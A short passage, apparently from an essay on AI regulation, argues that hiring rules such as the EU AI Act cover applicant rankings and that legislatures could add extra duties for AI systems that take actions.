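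That repair still wouldn't help applicants ranked too low on a list for the recruiter to reach. A rule about hiring would cover the list anyway, as the EU AI Act does. A legislature could therefore keep the basic protections for both versions and use the label to add duties for systems that act.
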